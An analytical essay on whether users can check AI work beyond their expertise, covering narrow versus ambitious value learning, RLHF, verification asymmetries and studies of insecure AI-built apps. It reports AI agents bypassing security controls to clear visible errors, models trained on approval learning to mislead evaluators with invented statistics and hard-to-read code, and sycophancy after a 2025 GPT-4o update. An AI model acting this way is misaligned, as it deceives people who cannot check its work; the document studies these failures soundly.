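# Checking AI work that exceeds the expertise of the people it is done for

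## Immediate wishes, long-run values and who can check the work

People now ask AI systems for software, proofs, financial analyses and business plans that they could not produce themselves. They then have to decide whether to accept the work, and may know too little to judge it. This problem bears on an old question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want: should a system carry out people's immediate wishes, or pursue what they value in the long run? A common argument for immediate wishes is that people can tell whether they got what they asked for. The objection is that this is true only in matters they understand.

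A shop owner might ask an AI coding tool for a database of her customers' addresses and past orders, with a page where she can log in and look things up. When she tests it, she can log in, add a customer and find him by searching. But she cannot tell whether a stranger could read the same records, because the page looks the same to her whether or not the database is secure.

Cases of this kind are common. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 public web applications built almost entirely through "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and an AI agent builds it. They found at least one exploitable vulnerability in 91% of the applications and broken access control, which lets people see or change things they have no right to, in 64%. In one application, the login page looked up the account by email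 address and let the visitor in without checking the password, with a comment in the code that the check should be added later. An owner who tested that page with her own password would have got in and concluded that it worked. The sample includes only applications with public code, and nobody knows how many of their makers could program, so 91% can't be taken as the rate for shop owners.

A scan of applications built with Lovable, a Swedish service that turns written descriptions into working websites, is closer to the shop's case. According to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, the German security firm Crissy Field found 34,545 Lovable projects that kept their data with one popular database service, and 24,664 of them let visitors read records without logging in. Some of those records may be harmless, such as a shop's public price list.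 The email addresses readable on 7,403 sites are harder to excuse, and restaurants and event organisers had exposed tens of thousands of orders and tickets, including payment information. Lovable responded that the whole industry has this configuration problem.

### Narrow and ambitious targets

The shop owner is the *principal*, the person or body an AI system works for and whose wishes it should serve. A system with a *narrow target* aims to do what she wants done in the current task. If it has an *ambitious target*, it aims at what she, or humanity, values in the long run, and it might conclude that she would be better off selling the shop.

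The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew the distinction in his 2015 essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, available on Arbital. At the ambitious end, an AI system learns a person's preferences over very distant outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns that the person is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a particular bug without introducing new problems. It does not pursue short-term goals wildly different from the person's own to serve their long-term values, though it may correct errors that they would be able to recognise as errors.

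Christiano argues for the narrow end mostly because it looks tractable and close to problems engineers already have. An ambitious system would need answers to questions on which people are uncertain and contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, or which kinds of creatures matter. He doubted that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many such cases, and he did not see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. Where a person's preferences are muddled, a narrow system need only do at least as well as a human would, and make improvements that people would reliably consider improvements.

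That standard depends heavily on recognition, which is easier in one of his two examples than in the other. A user can easily tell whether the meeting took place on Tuesday. With the bug, a user can see that the error message has gone, but "without introducing new problems" is a claim about the rest of the program, which someone who cannot read code has little way of assessing.

Christiano raised a related doubt himself. He wrote that a sufficiently clever machine will make significantly better long-term plans than humans, and that people will eventually want it to perform tasks in ways humans would never think of. This goes far beyond correcting simple errors that anyone can spot. So it was not clear to him that anything short of the maximally ambitious approach could solve the problem people ultimately care about.

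Christiano still defended the narrow approach. People have many clear instrumental goals, such as keeping effective control of their AI systems or acquiring resources, and a system could pursue these using its full ingenuity while still asking its users about new situations. It might also help a person deliberate with fewer mistakes, and what she concluded after long deliberation could then define her values. Finally, people working with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with short-term goals may be all they need. He expected narrow learning to make even superintelligent systems easier to control, but added that the relationship was not yet well understood.

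These replies still depend on what the person can judge. "Remaining in effective control" is a wish like any other, and a user may believe she controls a system when she does not.

### Why a wish that people can judge looks like a better training signal

The best-known method for training AI systems on human judgement is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. Non-expert contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from video games and robot simulations and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score r, fitted so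 that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)). The system was then trained to increase its predicted score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to language models. Contractors wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked its own attempts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF today as one part of the later stages of training, alongside a newer method that applies reinforcement learning where results can be verified.

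Ratings help only if they carry information about what one wants. Ratings of a robot's backflip do, since anyone can see within a few seconds whether it lands on its feet. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. Rohin Shah makes the same point in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019). A supervisor can often tell whether some behaviour meets her preferences even if she could not perform it, which is why learning from preferences, unlike imitation alone, can take a system past human performance.

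The signal is much worse for long-run values. The outcome may be decades away, and Shah adds that people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations nobody has met. A rater asked whether a policy will be good for humanity in 2100 can only guess, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to predict those guesses. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

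So narrow targets appear to have the same advantage in use as in training, because a principal who can see that a job went wrong can send it back. The shop owner's database is also a narrow target, but she cannot see whether that job went wrong.

### The objection, step by step

The objection generalises from her case.

1. The advantage of a narrow target over an ambitious one is that the principal can tell whether the system met the wish.
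2. Telling takes competence in the domain of the work.
3. AI systems increasingly do work that exceeds the principal's competence.
4. In such work satisfaction stops tracking fulfilment: the principal's approval no longer depends on whether she got what she asked for.
5. No aid, whether a test, an expert or another AI system, restores the tracking well enough.

Conclusion: in those domains, narrow targets lose their advantage over ambitious ones.

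The word "the" makes premise 1 a strong claim. Christiano's main reason for the narrow approach was tractability, and that reason holds even if every other premise is true. A system that only has to build a customer database needs no view on which creatures matter, whether or not the owner can audit the result. The argument therefore threatens only one advantage of the narrow approach, though probably the one that people cite with most confidence. It also does not show that ambitious targets are any better, since a principal who cannot judge a database can hardly judge a plan for the next fifty years.

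Premise 2 concerns the skill needed to judge work, which may be much less than the skill needed to produce it. Crissy Field's researchers sent read-only requests with the same key that each site gives to every visitor's browser, and looked at what came back. The shop owner could probably learn to do this, but she would first have to know that it was worth doing.

Premise 4 depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, and random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But a rater who cannot see that a database is unlocked makes the same mistake every time, and the reward model learns it. Outside training, agents can actively weaken security, not just neglect it. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in their audit to repairs in which an agent removed a visible error by weakening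 or bypassing a security control. In one application, a login service kept returning an error, and the agent added a second way to log in with a fixed username and password written into the code, which would look like a successful repair to a user who sees only the screen.

Working code is also weak evidence of secure code. On the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the agent-written code that functioned correctly still contained exploitable vulnerabilities. CzechCrunch reported in *Do košíku šlo zboží za 100 tisíc, ale strhla se jen koruna* that a buyer at a Czech gift voucher shop could get vouchers worth 100,000 crowns for one crown by altering the order data at checkout, because the server never compared the value of the vouchers with the sum paid. The story comes from a man who sells audits of AI-built software, so he has an interest in telling it, but the fault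 is simple and an honest customer would never run into it.

His business also gives a reason to doubt premise 5. A competent person examined the voucher shop and found its fault. If such audits are good enough, and principals can get them and know when to ask, then the first four premises show only that principals should hire an auditor. Cheaper aids help somewhat. Deng and colleagues found that better prompts and security-hardened agent software reduced the number of vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them. How good the checking must be depends on what the principal stands to lose.

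### Whose competence the work exceeds

Whether premise 3 is true depends on the principal. It is false, at least on this job, for a security engineer who ordered the same customer database, because she could open its access rules and read them. It has long been true for laypeople, since the shop owner could not have judged a human programmer's database either. But laypeople now order more of this work, often with no professional involved. Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day as of early 2026, according to figures that Deng and colleagues cite.

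AI work has recently begun to exceed the expertise of some specialists, most clearly in mathematics. In June 2026, the best AI model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them the work of an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

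These figures should be read with care. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had put about 4,000 problems to the model, so the company claimed results on fewer than one in ten. An expert may also fail to follow a paper because it is badly written, which better exposition might fix. It is less clear what would help when a paper is too long. Later that month OpenAI said that its model had settled part of a famous problem in mathematical physics with a 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company has withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

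## What it takes to check a piece of work

The physicists with the 1,147-page proof and the shop owner with her customer database must both decide whether to accept work they did not produce. They differ in what they know, how much time they have and how serious a mistake would be for them, so it makes little sense to call work checkable without saying who will check it and how.

### Two ways to be wrong

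A checker can approve work that does not meet the wish, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject work that does, which is a *false rejection*. A kind of work is *checkable* for a person if, with the time and tools she has, she can keep the rates of both mistakes at or below stated limits. Suppose a security engineer with a day and the full source code approves at most 5% of insecure databases and rejects at most 10% of secure ones. Databases are then checkable for her at those rates. They may not be if she has ten minutes and can see only the login page.

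The rate of accepting bad work and the rate of rejecting good work both need a limit, because a checker can get the first to zero by rejecting everything and the second to zero by approving everything.

How far an approval can be trusted also depends on how much of the submitted work is bad. A checker might accept 20% of bad work and reject 10% of good work. If 30 pieces in 100 are bad, she approves 6 of them and 63 of the 70 good ones, so about 9% of what she approves is bad. If 90 in 100 are bad, she approves 18 bad pieces and 9 good ones, so two thirds of what she approves is bad. The audit by Deng and colleagues suggests that the second case is plausible.

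A checker can even do worse than no checker. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) scores language models as judges of factual claims by taking each model's share of correct verdicts and subtracting the share it would get by always giving the more likely verdict. If only one piece in ten is bad, the checker above gives the right verdict 89% of the time, while someone who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time. This score treats rejecting good work and approving bad work as equally bad, which a principal rarely would. The shop owner might lose an afternoon to a needless repair, but a leak of her customers' addresses could put her out of business.

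The rates also depend on which faults occur. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to reject "Banana" than "London" as the capital of France. So an AI system that makes few but plausible mistakes may be harder to check than one that makes many silly ones.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Premise 2 of the objection was that telling whether a system met a wish takes competence in the domain of the work. Many problems in computing seem to refute this. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,023. A person who tries the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails nineteen times before she reaches 71 and finds that 8,023 = 71 × 113. Anyone can check this answer with one multiplication: 71 × 100 is 7,100, 71 × 13 is 923, and they add up to 8,023. The check takes no knowledge of number theory, and no wrong pair of numbers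 passes it.

With larger numbers, the difference between finding an answer and checking it becomes enormous. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. Finding the primes from their product alone is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Internet security depends on this difference.

NP is computer scientists' name for the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. According to a famous conjecture, some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But we can infer little from this about work in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

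Work can also be easier to make than to check. If a customer asks for a large number that is the product of exactly two primes, the maker can pick two primes and multiply them. If she receives only the product, she has to factor it to know whether it is what she ordered. If the maker also gives her the two primes, the check is easy, so how hard work is to check depends partly on what comes with it.

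A requirement can be easy to meet even when no method can check every piece of work against it. Anyone who has learned a little programming can write a program that eventually stops, for instance one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

If it is not clear that a program will stop, a customer can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This keeps false acceptances low but increases false rejections. It works well when simple solutions are easy to find, but if every good solution is complicated, she would reject them all.

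Security has some of the same structure. To confirm that strangers cannot read the customer records, a checker must rule out every way in, including ways that nobody has thought of. The builder can avoid much of this work by using a standard design she already knows is safe. Jan Leike points out in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is much easier to judge whether a suspected bug is real than to find it, which is one reason to have AI systems look for faults.

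Experiments suggest that recognising good work and producing it are partly separate abilities, at least in language models. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models generally learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could give the right answers themselves. When the researchers changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions, the models gave the new answers but still approved the old ones too, so their checking had fallen behind their production.

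Something similar holds for fiction. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small language models write several stories for the same prompt and then pick the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, a stronger model serving as referee, preferred these picks to stories from a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. But when the researchers trained a model against a judge with a fixed list of criteria, the judge's scores kept rising, while the referee's preference for the trained model's stories over the original model's stopped growing after a few hundred training steps. A judge's error rate on ordinary stories is therefore weak evidence of its error rate on stories from a model trained to score well with that judge.

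### The diner and the physician

Aristotle discusses who can judge a piece of work in the third book of the *Politics*, where he asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account. He considers the objection that only a physician can judge whether another physician has healed a patient properly, and that the same is true of every art. He answers in part that a crowd may judge better than its members would individually. He adds that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

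A shop owner who wants a page that she finds easy to use can judge it as Aristotle's dinner guest judges a meal, and no programmer can overrule her. But a guest cannot taste whether the fish will make him ill that night, and a householder notices draughts and dark rooms long before he learns whether the beams can carry heavy snow. Aristotle allows for this by limiting his claim to arts whose products people can recognise without possessing the art. In his rudder example, the pilot is not a layman, because he judges the carpenter's work with a skill that the carpenter lacks.

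In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates defends the physician's side. He and Critias discuss whether someone could have a general knowledge of what people know and do not know, separate from any particular subject. Socrates argues that such a person still could not tell a doctor from a quack. Testing a doctor means checking whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether he treats patients rightly, and only another doctor knows enough medicine to do either. If Socrates is right, general good sense will not help the shop owner much with her database. She can ask the AI system for its reasons and watch for contradictions, but she would have to know about databases to tell a sound answer from a fluent one.

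Socrates' examiner studies the doctor's words and actions but never asks how the patients are doing. A man whose dislocated shoulder has gone back into place can tell that the treatment worked, even if he has no idea how. For most illnesses, the outcome is weaker evidence, because many patients recover without treatment and some die despite excellent treatment. Plato is therefore right about much of medicine, but not about treatments whose success is obvious to the patient. He and Aristotle disagree less than they seem to, because Plato is asking who can judge the maker's reasoning and Aristotle is asking who can judge the product in use.

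### Bounded and unbounded checks

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) considers what university students need to know before they can safely hand work to AI. It uses a distinction from mathematics teaching between bounded and unbounded checks. A *bounded* check confirms an answer with little effort, without retracing how anyone arrived at it. A check is *unbounded* when there is nothing to substitute the answer into, so the checker has to judge whether the model suits the situation, whether the assumptions hold, or whether a step in a proof is valid and not just plausible.

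Osano illustrates the bounded kind with a matrix, or grid of numbers, whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction the matrix only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Suppose an AI system reports that (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying it by the matrix should give (3, −3). The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the result is (1, −1) and the report is wrong.

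Osano says in one place that students can use such a check to confirm a result they could not have produced, but in another that students who could not construct the eigenvectors cannot run this check. The first claim seems right, because the check takes a few multiplications and additions, and students only need to know what an eigenvector is to run it.

Osano also counts checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 as a bounded check. This is easy to do, but a wrong answer of 0.4 passes. It is better to call a check "bounded" only if it is both easy and complete, meaning that anything that passes is right. The shop owner's check of logging in with her own password is easy but very incomplete.

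A fishery gives an example of an unbounded check. In a standard model, a stock of P tonnes of fish grows by rP(1 − P/K) tonnes a year, where K is the largest stock the lake can support and r is the growth rate when fish are few. Growth peaks at rK/4 tonnes a year, when the stock is half of K, and this is the most that can be caught each year without the stock shrinking. If r is 0.4 and K is 10,000 tonnes, the formula gives 1,000 tonnes a year, which anyone with a calculator can confirm.

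Catching 1,000 tonnes a year would still be reckless. If r is actually 0.36, the stock grows by at most 900 tonnes a year, so that catch would shrink it every year until no fish were left. Even if both estimates are exact, one bad year that pushes the stock below 5,000 tonnes starts the same decline. Osano expects an AI system asked for a sustainable catch to confidently give the single figure rK/4. A user who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with that answer, but a defensible one would be a range well below rK/4, with the assumptions stated.

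Osano holds that an unbounded check takes about as much skill as doing the work, and often more, because avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one. Proofs written in ordinary prose are a good example (a computer can check one written in a formal language). Undergraduates can be poor at deciding whether a supposed proof is valid, and may judge it by its format and symbols instead of its logic. But Osano's claim is probably too strong as a general rule. A biologist who has forgotten all her calculus might still use her own expertise, like Aristotle's pilot, to notice that the surveys behind K covered only one bay of the lake.

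So premise 2 is false where a bounded check exists and the principal knows about it, and roughly true elsewhere. Most real work calls for checks of both kinds. The effort an unbounded check takes can also vary a great deal with how the maker presents the work. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, a reader deciding whether a scientific paper is reliable has to find its central claims and the evidence for each, recover the assumptions, including unstated ones, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims and the methods suit the question. Every new reader has to do this again. Ma attributes part of the effort to prose, which flattens an argument into a story that the reader must take apart. If authors also published a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions, readers could inspect one link at a time. This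 would probably help, though the map would also omit any assumption the author never noticed.

Osano concludes that students should delegate to AI only what they can verify independently. This is sensible advice for someone learning mathematics, but applied more widely it would rule out the shop owner's database and most of the work people have always hired builders, lawyers and dentists to do.

### What settles a wish

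The user's own experience, a mechanical test, an expert's reading, or later events can settle whether a piece of work did what the user wanted. A mechanical test is a procedure that a person or machine can carry out without judgement, such as counting or multiplying. An expert's reading is an open-ended check by someone with the skill for it. Six requests that the shop owner might make fit this scheme as follows.

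| Request | What settles it | What she can tell on the day |
|---|---|---|
| A rhyme for her father's birthday card | Her own experience | Whether she likes it |
| A staff rota in which nobody works more than five days in a row | A mechanical test | Whether it keeps to the rule, by counting |
| Product labels in Japanese, which she cannot read | An expert's reading | Whether they fit on the boxes |
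| The number of scarves to order for December | Later events | Whether the sums add up |
| A customer database with a login page | Her own experience, mechanical tests and an expert's reading | Whether it is pleasant to use and finds her customers |
| A week of meals for her father, who has kidney disease | All four | Whether he likes the food, and whether the salt stays under his doctor's limit |

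Premise 2 is clearly true of the labels and false of the rhyme. The rota is only slightly harder to check than the rhyme, because someone has to state the rule before anyone can count.

The person who asked for the database wants several things from it at once. She can tell from using it whether it is pleasant to use. An automated test can check whether a visitor can get in through the front page without a password, but an expert has to look for other ways in. The application could be pleasant but insecure, so whether it "works" has no single answer. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists websites, along with sudoku and crosswords, among the things that are hard to make and easy to check. Wei writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but that it is quick to verify that the site is working properly. That is true of what a visitor can see,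 but unlike a completed sudoku, a website also has a server that most visitors will never look at.

Some aspects of the meals are also easier to check than others. Her father knows whether he likes them, and she can add up the salt if the figures on the packets are right. His doctor would need to judge whether he should also cut down on potassium, and his next blood tests may show whether the diet suits him.

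Later events can also fail to show whether someone got what they wanted. If a shop owner orders 400 scarves and sells the last one on 20 December, she knows that 400 was not too many, but she cannot tell whether she would have sold 450 or 700. If 90 are left over, the forecast may have been poor or the winter may have been mild. She also has to wait months for this evidence, even though the order is a narrow target, so slow evidence is not a problem only for long-run values.

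## Being satisfied and getting what was asked for

When the shop owner logs in to her new database and finds her customers' records, she is *satisfied*, meaning that she believes the AI system did what she wanted and she approves the work. Whether the system *fulfilled* her wish depends on the database, not on what she believes about it. Satisfaction and fulfilment can combine in four ways.

| | The work does what she wanted | The work does not do what she wanted |
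|---|---|---|
| **She approves it** | She counts the days in the staff rota, finds that nobody works more than five in a row, and pins it up | The database finds every customer, but strangers can read it too |
| **She sends it back** | The Japanese labels are correct, but they are so much shorter than the English that she thinks half the text is missing | The search page cannot find a customer she added a minute ago |

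Her verdicts on the rota and the search page are right. Sending back the labels wastes her time and money, and if a developer trained a translation system on many verdicts like hers, the system would learn to pad its labels. Approving the open database is worse, because she then stops looking for faults. She may hear about the leak from an angry customer or never hear of it, as can happen with what economists call a credence good.

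Premise 4 of the objection was that when work exceeds the principal's competence, her satisfaction stops tracking whether she got what she asked for. A simple measure of tracking is the share of good work she approves minus the share of bad work she approves. If she approves all good work and no bad work, the difference is 100 points. If she approves 70% of each, the difference is zero, and her approval carries no information about whether the work is good. The difference is negative if bad work looks better to her than good work.

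Her lack of competence could lower this number by itself, because she would approve good and bad work at more similar rates. Training could lower it further if a system learns to win her approval without doing better work. The evidence for these two claims differs.

### Laypeople reading medical answers

Nearly everyone needs medical advice, but few people can judge it. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine site, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each of the model's answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers used these ratings to class 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They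 then showed laypeople a mixture of answers from doctors and high- and low-accuracy answers from the AI.

When the laypeople did not know the source, they rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they were likely to follow the advice, some of which was potentially harmful. In another experiment, 98 people tried to tell which answers a doctor had written. They were right about half the time and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

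One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix his subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. The model's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both answers sound sensible to someone who knows nothing about lungs.

The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The "low accuracy" group could include an answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so not all of its answers were plainly wrong. Some of the doctors' answers were hasty and full of typing errors, which made them easy to match. The AI answers came from a model now at least two years old.

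Newer chatbots seem to know more medicine, but the results depend heavily on how people use them. Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) describes a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots alone reached the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, while people using the same chatbots did worse. The headline's figure comes from a different study, which tested free chatbots available in February 2025 with questions written to provoke misleading answers. If 95% of answers are right, a patient who cannot judge them will still mostly get good advice because the chatbot is accurate, but her approval of an answer is very little evidence that it is right.

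### How training on approval can reward seeming right

Suppose half of an AI system's answers are right and half are wrong, and half of each group are polished and the rest plain. A rater who cannot judge the subject approves 80% of polished answers and 40% of plain ones, whether or not they are right. Each round of training weights each kind of answer by how often she approves it, so the ratio of polished to plain answers doubles. After one round, two thirds of the answers are polished, and after three rounds, eight ninths are. Her approval rate has risen from 60% to about 76%, but half of the answers are still wrong.

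Coin tosses would have taught the system nothing, but her mistakes follow a pattern.

A poor rater can still teach a system to be right more often. Suppose she notices a few faults and approves 90% of polished right answers, 70% of polished wrong ones, 50% of plain right ones and 30% of plain wrong ones. After one round, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 58%, while the share of polished answers again rises to two thirds. Real training is more complicated, but it also pushes the system toward both correctness and polish. Which push has more effect depends on how well the rater can judge and on whether it is easier for the system to be right or to seem right.

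Real raters make systematic mistakes, some of which lead to *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training AI systems to score well on models of such preferences sometimes made their answers less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which this kind of preference data biases the reward used in training, which then changes the system's behaviour.

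### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether training on approval leads models to mislead people. The paper distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward depends on whether an answer is correct, and the human reward depends on whether a person with limited time approves it. The proxy reward is an automatic stand-in for that person's verdict, such as a reward model.

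The models did two kinds of task. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, it wrote a Python program, which was correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The models were small even for the time, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

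For the reading questions, the researchers tried two proxies. A "task-specific" reward model imitated human verdicts on similar answers and arguments. A "general" one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the outputs of two models. For the programming tasks, the proxy approved any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests. This proxy agreed with human evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

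The researchers chose evaluators with relevant skills. For the reading questions, they hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial. Ten computing and engineering students with Python experience judged the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct verdicts and were not told whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

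Training made people approve more answers, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and proxy reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

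The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

An invented example, using the false acceptance rates from the experiment, shows how such a change affects someone who relies on approval. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and its user approves 80% of the right ones and 41% of the wrong ones. She then approves 60.5% of all answers, and 66% of those are right. If her false acceptance rate rises to 65.1%, she approves 72.6% of all answers, but only 55% of those are right. A developer who saw only her approval rate would think the system had improved by 12 points.

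The invented 80% is high compared with the experiment. If half of the answers there were also right, the task-specific error rates imply that evaluators approved about 55% of right answers before training and 48% afterwards. After training, they would then have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. These estimates are rough because the two kinds of rate cover different sets of questions.

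The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented statistics and selected quotations more convincing. The programming model began to write code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

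Programmers often miss faults they could have found, but less effort does not explain the change here. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

In an appendix, the researchers trained the models on the true reward, which counted only correct answers and fully working programs. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than it had with the proxy rewards. This suggests that most of the harm came from what the proxies rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

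### How much the experiment shows

The evaluators of the reading questions lacked time more than skill. They had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes. The people who settled the correct answers had no time limit. So the experiment concerns work that people could not check in the time they had, whereas the shop owner could not check her database even if she had all week. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability, which would have tested the competence gap more directly.

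It is also hard to say how the results would carry over to the much stronger models of 2026. A stronger model gets more questions right, so people have fewer wrong answers to approve, but its arguments for wrong answers may also be more convincing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They inspected the experiment's code and found that in training it cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the story at all. The reading model therefore mostly had to guess, and the reward models could only grade how its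 guesses sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how far ordinary training leads models to do so.

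Wen's team responded to the critique in another version of it, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have the same problem. They had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

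The second reply is somewhat persuasive, although the original paper should have mentioned the choice. A judge who cannot see the story is much like a shop owner who cannot see whether her database is locked. But an AI system that builds a database can read its own code, while the model in the original experiment usually could not read the passage it needed. In the corrected experiment, both the model and the judge had the story. So neither version tested the case that matters most for premise 4, in which the system has the information it needs to be right and the judge does not.

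Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model with the stories cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so they concluded that there was no "reward hacking", which they define as the proxy reward rising while the true reward falls. This is only partly reassuring for premise 4, since satisfaction can diverge from fulfilment even if accuracy stays the same. They ran no study with human evaluators, so their results do not show whether people would have approved more wrong answers.

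They did not rerun the task-specific setting either, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. It has the same faults, so it would be unwise to treat that rise as typical of RLHF. The programming result, a rise in false acceptance from 29.6% to 47.9% with small models from 2024, is more credible. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

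### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The critics distinguish the hired raters of ordinary RLHF from the users of a finished product, and agree that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. In Lambert's example, a user claimed to be God, and the model replied that the user was "stepping into something very big".

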